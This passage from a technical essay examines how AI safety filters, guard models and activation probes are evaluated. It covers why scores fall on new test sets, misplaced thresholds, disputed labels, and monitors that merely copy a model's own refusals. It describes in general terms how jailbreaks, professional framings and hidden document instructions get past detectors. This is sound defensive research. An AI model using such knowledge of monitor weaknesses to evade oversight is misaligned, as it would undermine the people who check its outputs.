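A filter can score lower on new examples without being worse at recognising harm. The new test set may contain harder examples, or a different mix of harmful and harmless ones. People may reasonably dispute its labels, or it may test for something the filter was not built to detect. Whoever built the set may also have picked prompts that filters tend to miss. Two studies that attribute very large falls to overfitting show how much these differences can matter.

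### A different class mix

Accuracy is the share of all examples that a filter labels correctly. If a share h of the examples is harmless, then

accuracy = h × (1 − false-positive rate) + (1 − h) × recall

Most filters are better at passing harmless texts than at catching harmful ones, so their accuracy drops when a test contains fewer harmless examples. F1 also depends on the share of harmful examples. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 when half the examples are harmful and 0.59 when a tenth are.

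In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young compared the accuracy of ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that he created for the study. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench (a set of plain requests), two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. Most of the new prompts present a request as research or corporate business. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young considers this consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks and suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts.

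About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A filter that allowed everything would therefore be about 32 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, and a filter that flagged everything would be about 32 points more accurate.

One of the ten models, a community version of Llama Guard, allowed almost everything. It passed 99.4% of the harmless prompts and caught 4.5% of the harmful ones. Even if these rates were the same on both sets, its accuracy would fall by 30 points. The paper's table of gaps omits this model, but a chart shows a 31-point fall that doesn't match any of the other nine.

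### Recall on the public and new prompts

Young doesn't report recall separately for the public and new prompts, but the published totals are enough to estimate it. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 204 (21.8%) of all 935 harmful prompts. It correctly labelled 36 (24.8%) of the 145 new prompts, of which 135 are harmful and 10 are harmless. If it allowed all 10 harmless prompts, it caught 26 of the 135 harmful ones (19%). If it flagged all 10, it caught 36 (27%). The rest of the 204 were among the 800 harmful public prompts, so its recall there was 21–22%.

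The reported 26-point gap therefore shows no clear loss of recall. The change in class mix alone would produce a gap of about 24 points. The same calculation for all nine models in the table gives these estimates:

| Filter | Reported fall in accuracy, in points | Estimated recall, public prompts | Estimated recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
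| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

These estimates assume that the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The paper's dataset table gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but its rows add up to 1,545 because they list 610 harmless prompts, while the total uses 510. The 510 is probably right, since the paper's error analysis also uses it and it reproduces the overall accuracy scores. WildGuard's published figures are inconsistent by about five prompts, too few to matter. The ranges cover only the uncertainty about the ten harmless prompts. Sampling error could also shift recall on the new prompts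 by up to about 8 points either way.

Five of the nine filters clearly caught a smaller share of the new prompts. For the other four, any drop was either small or undetectable with a sample of this size.

The estimates also give reason to doubt Young's advice to choose filters by the size of the gap. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as the 5B model, and it correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% for the 5B model. The 8B model's gap is larger mainly because it did much better on the public prompts.

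### Why did Qwen3Guard miss so many of the new prompts?

The class mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Its recall fell by somewhere between 53 and 62 points, about as much as its accuracy.

Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training examples but doesn't say whether they include either of the two jailbreak collections in the study. Other developers have used these collections. One version of *GuardNet* was trained on the first, and Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes a detector of prompt injections, lists the second among its datasets.

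The public jailbreaks were hard for filters in general. The models together got 55–57% of them wrong, compared with 9–28% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, depending on the category. All these prompts were public, so the difference must come largely from the kind of prompt.

The two filters closest to Qwen3Guard on the public prompts, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, also lost 31 to 48 points of recall on the new prompts. Whatever made the new prompts hard for those two could also explain much of Qwen3Guard's loss. The rest may be specific to Qwen3Guard, although all three could have trained on the same public prompts.

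The wording of the prompts is another plausible cause. The Qwen team told a language model to include words such as "bomb" and "TNT" when generating prompts about explosives. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This keeps the filter from treating "make" as a sign of danger, but the filter can still tell the two apart by the alarming noun alone. Many of Young's new prompts contain no such word. If this is why Qwen3Guard missed them, it did overfit, by learning to rely on alarming words rather than by memorising test prompts.

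### Disputed labels

Some of the misses may not be mistakes. Young labelled ten "boundary cases" as prompts to refuse, and the models together got 89% of them wrong by these labels. The published examples of these cases include a household safety question and a student's question about an exam topic. In another category, a bereaved customer asks for a late refund. A company might want its customer-service chatbot to refuse that request, but few people would call it harmful.

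The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that they applied the same standard, but a filter with a different policy could still classify the prompts differently.

Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. An operator can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Young describes the program that read the filters' verdicts but doesn't mention "controversial". If the program counted that verdict as safe or couldn't read it, Qwen3Guard's recall would look worst on borderline prompts, which are common in the new set.

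The choice of mode can even reverse the result of a comparison. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for the 8B model on two public sets of prompts:

| Mode | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

The same filter scores 23 points lower on OpenAI Moderation than on Aegis in strict mode, but 5 points higher in loose mode. The Qwen team attributes this to Aegis's stricter labelling rules. The team also found that labelling rules differ more for prompts than for answers, possibly because borderline prompts are labelled safe in some datasets on the assumption that the AI model will answer them safely.

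Relabelling can change a large share of a test set's labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and 27.5% switched between harmful and harmless. A filter that agreed perfectly with the new labels would be only 72.5% accurate by the old ones. When annotators disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale, so many of the disputed prompts were probably borderline.

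*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes three reasons why annotators disagree, using examples labelled by language models. Annotators may misapply the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the answer. The policy may be unclear, as when a user asks for something unsafe in a hypothetical scenario. Or annotators may hold different values, for example about sexual content. Better instructions can fix the first problem and a clearer policy can fix the second. For the third, someone has to decide whose view the filter should follow.

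*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model and checks 1,420 of its failures on English benchmarks against the developers' own policy. In the developers' judgment, 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, while only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabeled. The paper attributes the difference to annotators' tendency to label borderline cases as harmful.

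Some of those 77% may be differences in policy rather than labelling errors. Checking only the failures also exaggerates the correction, because a filter can get credit for flagging a harmless prompt that was mislabelled as harmful, and nobody reviewed those cases. Even if 77% of Qwen3Guard's misses on the new prompts were also labelling errors, removing them would raise its recall to only 64–71%, still well below its recall on the public prompts. Labelling errors could therefore explain a large part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

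Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that a shift in the data, overfitting to a style of prompt or real differences in ability could also explain the gap. Young also warns that the choice of attacks may have favoured kinds expected to succeed, and that the program could have misread some verdicts. On the available evidence, prompt style and debatable labels seem at least as likely to explain the gap as leaked prompts.

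### Prompts chosen because filters miss them

A filter will do badly on a test built from its own mistakes. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of 1,000 harmful prompts, and someone builds a "hard" test from the 100 that the first filter missed. The first filter's recall on this test is 0%. If the two filters' mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, the second filter's recall drops from 90% to 36%, even though nobody used its verdicts to select the prompts. Both scores fall although the filters haven't changed and the test contains no new kind of harm.

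In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a milder version of this effect on language tasks. They used 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from four test sets, then scored all the models on what was left. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the strongest model was used to remove the easy examples, no model scored above 45% on the rest.

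Models did especially badly if they shared a base model with the model used to remove examples, and the ranking of the models also depended on which model was used for the removal. Human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining examples, so selecting for difficulty also selected for disputed labels.

Red-teaming collections can have the same problem, because people often save only the attacks that got through. Such a collection is useful for finding and fixing weaknesses, but recall on it isn't comparable with recall on an ordinary test set. Young doesn't describe using filters' verdicts to choose the new prompts, so the effect in that study is probably weaker and comes from the choice of attack styles.

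### A detector tested on a different task

The second study, *GuardNet*, treats an even larger fall as evidence of memorisation. As mentioned earlier, the F1 of Protect AI's detector dropped from 1.000 on one test to 0.000 on another. The first test consists of 50 synthetic prompts, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. The second consists of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

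Protect AI built the detector to find prompt injections in English, and states in the model card that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful requests in JailbreakBench are plain requests, such as one for a defamatory article, and contain no injections. An injection detector should let them through, and this one flagged none of them and about 1% of the harmless requests. The change of task is enough to explain the fall in the score, so the result isn't evidence that the detector memorised anything.

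Another specialised detector in the comparison, built to recognise jailbreaks, also caught only 8% of the harmful requests, and it flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, caught 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, so the requests weren't hard for every system.

The score of exactly zero for Protect AI's detector is also misleading. *GuardNet* reports each detector's best F1 score over a range of thresholds. Flagging everything would have given 0.667, so the search can't have included a threshold low enough to do that for this detector. Its AUC was 0.600, so it scored harmful requests slightly higher than harmless ones.

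GuardNet scored 0.714 on these requests, which is only a little better than flagging everything. At the threshold that gave this score, it caught 85% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

Finding out whether Protect AI's detector overfits would require testing it on new prompt injections. Existing results conflict. Protect AI reports a recall of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it didn't train on, and its other figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. But astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, the model card for a retrained version, reports a recall of only 36.7% for the original detector on another set of injections, with no false positives.

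In the second result, the detector appears to have caught 22 of 60 prompts, so its true recall on such prompts could be anywhere from 26% to 49%, far below 99.7%. A fall this large on the detector's own task is a better reason to suspect overfitting than the score of zero on JailbreakBench. It is still weak evidence, because it comes from one developer presenting an improved version, and the two test sets may define an injection differently.

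### Controls that separate the explanations

Each control below rules out a different explanation for a fall:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report recall and the false-positive rate separately | A change in class mix as the cause of a fall in recall | All the other explanations |
| Give both test sets the same class mix | The same, for accuracy, precision and F1 | All the other explanations |
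| Run a second filter with different development data on both sets | That the new set is harder for every filter, if the second filter keeps its score | Whether the first filter memorised examples or learned a shortcut |
| Have people rate difficulty and label the examples under the filter's own policy | Disputed labels, a change of task, and examples that are harder for people | Examples that are easy for people but hard for filters |
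| Include new examples from the old distribution | Strict overfitting, if the score on them holds up | Shortcuts that also work on these examples |

To guard against selection effects, the developer also has to choose the new examples without looking at any filter's verdicts.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used several of these controls together in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built four new test sets for SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage of text, using nearly the same procedure for each. One set used new passages from Wikipedia, the source of the original test, and the others used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. The team ran more than 100 existing models on the new sets. The graduate students and postdocs on the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

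| Source of the new passages | Average fall for the models, in F1 points | Fall for people, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia passages, the models' scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, so years of reusing the old test had caused little overfitting. Human scores fell by at most 3 points on the other sources, such as Reddit and Amazon, so difficulty for human readers explains only a small part of the fall in the models' scores there. By elimination, the models depended on some feature of Wikipedia text that the other sources lack. Without the new Wikipedia set, the falls on Reddit and Amazon could have been mistaken for overfitting to the old test questions.

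A comparison filter can also give a numerical estimate of how much harder the new examples are. Liu and colleagues paired each guard model with the general model behind it for this purpose. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed a more general method for language models. They run a group of reference models on both the old and the new test and fit a curve that predicts a model's old score from its new one. If H is this curve, then

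inflation = old score − H(new score)

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new one. Reference models that score 60% on the new test typically score 37% on the old one. The model's score on the old test is therefore inflated by 35 points, although its two scores differ by only 12.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on language models they deliberately trained on test material. It detected 98% of the models whose inflated scores didn't carry over to new examples of the same kind. If some reference models have seen the test, the method is less likely to report inflation and may miss real cases. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models, and a developer with only two or three other filters would get a much rougher curve.

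Using too few human raters to match new images to old ones can widen the gap between old and new accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues used ratings from five people instead of ten, the matching bias described earlier got worse, and the gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

For Qwen3Guard, a small experiment could separate the remaining explanations. Someone could rewrite the old plain requests from JailbreakBench in a professional framing, and rewrite the new requests as plain ones. People would check that each rewrite asks for the same thing and that Qwen3Guard's policy forbids it. This gives four sets, and the pattern of recall would point to a cause:

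| Old, plain | Old, professional framing | New, plain | New, professional framing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Low | The filter depends on plain wording |
| High | High | Low | Low | It learned the old requests, or the new ones are harder |
| High | Low | Low | Low | It memorised the old wording, or both the framing and the new requests are hard |
| High | High | High | High | Disputed labels or misread verdicts caused the original fall |

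Testing a second filter that had never trained on JailbreakBench would help interpret the two ambiguous rows. If it caught the new plain requests as often as the old ones, the new requests wouldn't be harder in general, and memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

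## When can an overfitted filter still pass?

An overfitted filter can keep its score on new harms if the new examples contain the same shortcut as the development data. It can also pass if the developer looks only at recall, AUC or an average, because any of these can stay high while the filter fails in use.

### New examples made in the old way

Suppose a developer asks a language model to write 1,000 harmful requests for training and takes the harmless ones from real users. The model starts most of its requests with "Explain in detail how to", and the filter learns to flag that phrase. After freezing the filter, the developer asks the same model for 300 requests in a new category. These start the same way, so the filter catches nearly all of them. The developer has learned very little about how the filter handles the new harm, even though the category is new and no request is a near-copy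 of a training request.

Later steps in making the data can introduce similar artifacts. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early design in which the developers translated only harmful prompts into other languages. The filter learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, and it scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. A test set made the same way would have contained no harmless Chinese sentences, so it would have shown excellent recall on Chinese prompts without revealing these false positives. The developers now translate a harmless counterpart along with each harmful prompt.

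As with labels from a single language model, a filter can get credit for repeating human annotators' recurring mistakes if the same people label both the training data and the test. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared people's labels with those of three language models that had read the same rules, and examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. In their judgement, one recurring mistake was that people flagged texts that merely looked harmful, such as political criticism of public figures, without applying the rules.

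Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco AI Defense, want to replace short definitions with one detailed document per harm category. Their document on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Each document is the source of the classification instructions, labelling guidelines, customer documentation and test suites, so these all change when it does. This makes labels much more consistent. On real ChatGPT conversations, pairs of language models disagreed on 2 to 66 labels per 1,000 when they read a one-paragraph definition. With the full document, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000.

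However, agreement shows only that the models read the document in the same way. Suppose the document on fraud omits fake rental listings. The labelling guidelines and test suite will then omit them too, so a filter that misses every fake listing can still get a perfect score. Berlin and Swanda didn't test for this kind of overfitting. They kept their two evaluation datasets out of the work on the documents, but their routine procedure checks each correction on the test set that prompted it, which makes that set development data for the document.

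HaloGuard's developers were in a similar position because they judged its failures against the same policy that had generated the training data.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of safeguard, meant to protect language models from attackers who retrain them to give harmful answers. The method pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that retraining has less to recover. It also worked on kinds of harm that the researchers left out when applying the defence, but they claim this only for harms drawn from the same distribution as the attack data.

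In their question-answering experiments, the attack data came from BeaverTails, a public dataset with 14 harm categories, and the classifier that judged the answers was trained on BeaverTails too. A developer who withholds one category from a single dataset runs the same kind of test. The category changes, but the writers, the format and perhaps the judge stay the same.

Public benchmarks can also share sources with the training data. The smaller version of HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, where it wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. To make its synthetic training prompts more realistic, the developers modelled their style on real prompts, including some from the training parts of four of the seven benchmarks. They never used the test parts, so this isn't leakage, but the filter could still have learned the style of those four benchmarks.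 Reporting a separate average for the other three would take no extra testing, but a second filter's scores would be needed to check whether those three are simply harder or easier.

The most direct way to check for shared origin is to replace one source at a time. The developer could have outsiders write 200 harmful prompts for a category where the original model wrote 200. If true recall is 90% on the old source and 80% on the new one, sets of this size have about an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. Using a language model from another company would cost far less than hiring expert writers, but its prompts may share some patterns with the first model's. Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no new prompts, but it can miss patterns that all the datasets share, for example because the same model labeled them.

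The policy text is harder to replace. Someone who hasn't read it could write test cases from its purpose alone, for example "stop people from cheating our customers", but settling the disagreements that follow would take work. When Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label HarmBench conversations under different definitions of non-violent crime, the labels differed in 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, a narrower category, they differed in only 3 to 20 per 1,000.

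### Harmless texts about dangerous topics

A filter that flags every mention of drugs, weapons or hacking will catch most new requests for help with them, whoever writes the requests. If only 1% of harmless messages mention these topics, the filter's false-positive rate will be 1%, which is within the limit in the earlier test plan. But it would still block every harmless message that nurses, security engineers and novelists write about these topics.

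Benign twins are harmless counterparts of harmful examples. They can expose a filter that relies on topic or vocabulary, because each pair shares both. HaloGuard's developers use these twins in training, and their source data contain 155,769 of them. Their policy lists the words that each narrow type of harm shares with legitimate work. For arson, these include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", which a fire investigator also needs. The developers then generate a twin with one of nine legitimate purposes, such as journalism, history or law enforcement.

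They also keep each harmful prompt, its twin, its disguised versions and its translations together in either the training data or the test data. If the harmful prompt were in the training data and its twin in the test data, the filter might recognise the topic and give the twin the wrong label, or benefit from having seen similar text. Either way, the score would partly measure familiarity with the topic. HaloGuard's benchmark averages don't show how much the twins helped. Measuring that would require comparing HaloGuard with the same model trained without them.

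In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used twins to test probes that had never been trained on any. He trained a probe for each of five language models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then froze the probes and thresholds. The first test combined 320 more AdvBench requests with 250 questions from the XSTest benchmark that use alarming words innocently, such as how to kill a Python process. The second used 70 pairs of twins, which language models wrote and Schwarz checked for a shared topic and similar form.

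| Model that the probe reads | AUC, first test | AUC, twins | Harmful twins caught | Harmless twins flagged | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 0% |

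All five probes carried over to the new requests almost perfectly when judged by recall alone, but they also flagged most of the harmless twins. XSTest did not reveal this problem, although it is designed to expose such mistakes. One likely reason is that many of its questions use a dangerous word for something ordinary, whereas the harmless twins concern the dangerous subject itself, as when a security team analyses malware after an attack.

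A better threshold would have helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the miss rate and false-positive rate still averaged 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83–93% of pairs, but scores also varied by topic. If a harmful and a harmless request about malware score 0.9 and 0.8, and a pair about fraud scores 0.5 and 0.4, the harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

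Other types of classifier trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. More varied data may help. Schwarz also built probes from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories and set their thresholds on separate requests from the same collection. These probes caught 87–97% of the harmful twins and flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. They also used a different method, so the improvement may not be due to the data alone. On three other collections of twins, their recall ranged from 56% to 91%.

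The labels are mostly one person's judgement, but a language model that labelled all 900 requests in the four collections agreed with Schwarz on 94% of them, and removing the pairs where they disagreed changed the AUC by at most 0.023. The sample of 70 pairs is small but large enough to detect a failure of this size. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 69%, has a 95% interval of 56–79%.

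A filter trained on twins can also pass without recognising harm. Probes trained on some of Schwarz's 70 pairs had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the others. But a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.955 when trained and tested the same way, so the two halves of each pair must differ systematically in vocabulary. The same kind of classifier had scored only 0.535 when trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions. A filter trained and tested on twins from one process might learn only how that process expresses a legitimate purpose.

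HaloGuard's nine purposes carry the same risk, since a filter could learn to treat historical or journalistic wording as a sign that a prompt is harmless. The developers try to prevent this by adding harmful prompts with educational and research pretexts.

Developers therefore need harmless twins from a source that the filter didn't train on. Writing a twin for every harmful example roughly doubles the writing, and someone who knows the field has to confirm that the twins are harmless. But a few dozen pairs are enough to find failures as large as these. Collecting harmless messages from people who work with dangerous topics takes less work, though these messages won't match the harmful examples as closely.

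### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if all the scores move up or down together. An operator who has fixed a threshold will notice such a change immediately. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5:

| Test set | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
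| New texts with low scores | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| New texts with high scores | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The filter ranks all three sets perfectly. On the second set it catches nothing, and on the third it flags everything.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found both problems in prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. Meta's larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUC of 0.993 on a set of jailbreaks and missed only 1% of them, but it flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the same test. The threshold was imprecise, since only about four of the 399 harmless prompts used to set it scored above it. That imprecision could explain a rate of about 2%, but not 16.6%.

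Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that Biswas prompted to act as a detector, erred in the other direction. He tested it on instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to answer in code or in another language. It missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, even though its AUC was 0.909. The AUC had been 0.960 on the original data, so the ranking got worse, and Biswas slightly overstates the case when he calls this a pure calibration failure, meaning that the scores rank the texts well and only the threshold is wrong. But a lower threshold would have caught more attacks, and the detector flagged so few harmless documents that there was room to lower it.

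Some of the study's bad results do not come from moving a threshold to new data. The three released detectors that Biswas tested already missed 53–84% of attacks in the dataset he used to set their thresholds. His main finding, that the detectors are nearly certain whenever they miss an attack, also depends heavily on the thresholds. The released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so these detectors will always appear at least 97% sure that the attack is harmless.

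The ranking and the threshold often fail together. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four language models on XSTest, which also contains 200 harmful questions. The probes' AUC was 0.88–0.93 on types of XSTest question they hadn't trained on, but 0.67–0.84 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest questions caught only 19–34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

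Some of this drop may be strict overfitting. The probes used for OR-Bench had trained on all 450 XSTest questions, so Tsatsos apparently set the 90% threshold on their training data. Probes tend to give more extreme scores to questions they trained on than to new ones, which would make the threshold too high. Consistent with this explanation, the probes caught 59–81% of the same OR-Bench prompts at their default threshold.

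The default threshold flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are labeled harmless. A developer who measured false positives only on ordinary instructions would have missed this weakness. Some of the harmless labels may be wrong, because they come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after a successor replaces the model it reads. He applied the same probes, unchanged, to reasoning models that another company had trained from the original four. On OR-Bench, AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, but at the default threshold the probes now flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. An operator who checked only AUC after a model update would miss these false positives.

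Finding a misplaced threshold takes almost no extra work, because anyone who can calculate AUC already has the scores. The developer only has to apply the frozen threshold to them and report recall and the false-positive rate. Correcting the threshold takes more work, because it requires one batch of labelled examples from the new source to set the threshold and a second to measure the result.

### Monitors that copy the model's own refusals

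A probe can also score well on harm by detecting when the language model is about to refuse. The model's activations can reveal this, and models refuse many harmful requests. But such a probe will tend to miss the harmful requests that the model would answer, which are the ones for which an operator most needs a separate filter.

In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues described earlier, 15 language models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. With the same number of false alarms, a version of the Latent Guard monitor that reads activations at the last position before the reply caught 44%. The original version, which reads them at the end of the user's request, caught 23%. Both versions had an AUC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those used in training, so an ordinary test could not have shown this difference.

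To test whether each version judged the prompt itself or copied the model's refusal, the team looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that judges the prompt should give similar results whichever model it reads, while the score of one that copies the refusal should follow its own model's decision. On the team's scale, 0 means that the monitor does not follow its own model, and a direct reading of the model's tendency to refuse gives about 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

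On the rewritten prompts used to measure detection, the later version scored 0.42. The team tried 38 monitors on those prompts, and every one that clearly caught more than the model refused also followed the model's decisions. (A few monitors did much better than refusals on one kind of harmless prompt, but they paid for it elsewhere.)

The later version flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the models refused and 18% of those they answered. The 18% figure is more useful to an operator who wants a backup, but even it may overstate the protection. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, and as an answer otherwise. In a sample of 135 of these "answers" to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words, so the monitor may often have detected a refusal that the phrase search missed.

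Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, caught 40% of the harmful prompts overall and 19% of those the models answered. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the better probes can't serve as an independent check on the model.

A developer can test for this by measuring recall only on harmful prompts that the model answers. Running the model on every test prompt is easy, but someone then has to judge whether each reply really helps, which takes a lot of work. This method also leaves fewer useful examples. If a model refuses 80% of 300 harmful prompts, only 60 remain.

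### Averages that hide a failed category

Pooling examples can hide a weak category, as the earlier example of fraud and self-harm requests showed. Giving every category equal weight doesn't prevent this. Suppose a company requires an average recall of at least 85% across ten categories. Its filter catches 97% of harmful requests in nine of them and 10% of requests about human trafficking. The average is (9 × 97 + 10)/10 = 88.3%, so the filter passes.

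The average refusal rate also depends heavily on the mix of phrasings in the test. Mishra and colleagues' models refused 32% of harmful prompts overall. They refused 65% of prompts with changes such as slang and misspellings, but only 5% of those that presented the request as serving a legitimate purpose, such as asking about fraud techniques for "effective fraud prevention". With 1,000 prompts of the first kind and 100 of the second, the models would refuse about 59%.

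An overfitted filter can also pass if developers measure its false-positive rate on only one kind of harmless prompt. One probe in the study was trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. When the team set its threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, it caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the models refused just 4% of them. On the full mix of harmless prompts, the probe was no better than the refusals.

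Setting a minimum score for every category and every kind of harmless text would fix this. A test that screens for large failures can be small. A filter with 90% true recall in a category has only a 4% chance of catching 15 or fewer of 20 independent prompts, while a filter with 50% true recall has a chance of over 99%. The company could therefore investigate any category in which the filter catches 15 or fewer.

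With ten categories, there is a 36% chance that at least one will fall below this line even if recall is 90% in all of them, so a low-scoring category needs a second test on new prompts. The 20 prompts in each category should differ in more than wording, because similar prompts provide less evidence. The screening needs 200 prompts in total, plus another 20 for each repeat test.

### Harms that nobody thought to include

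All of these checks depend on someone having thought of the harm. HaloGuard's developers can measure how well their data cover each of the 2,940 subcategories in its policy, but they can't do this for a harm that is missing from the list. Holding out a category doesn't imitate an unexpected harm very well, because the developer chose the category from a list of known harms. Unexpected harms may be harder to recognise than known ones, or they may be rarer.

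Some harms that no rule forbids will appear in real traffic. Reviewers who read a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate recall, as described earlier, can also report any they find worrying. If they read 3,000 messages and find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the share of unflagged messages containing a harm they would recognise, which could still be 1,000 in a million. At half a minute per message, the review takes 25 hours. It covers only what current users do, so the company would have to repeat it regularly with new samples to cover new uses.

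Nor, as the discussion of red-teaming explained, can a fixed test measure how well the filter resists people who adapt to it.
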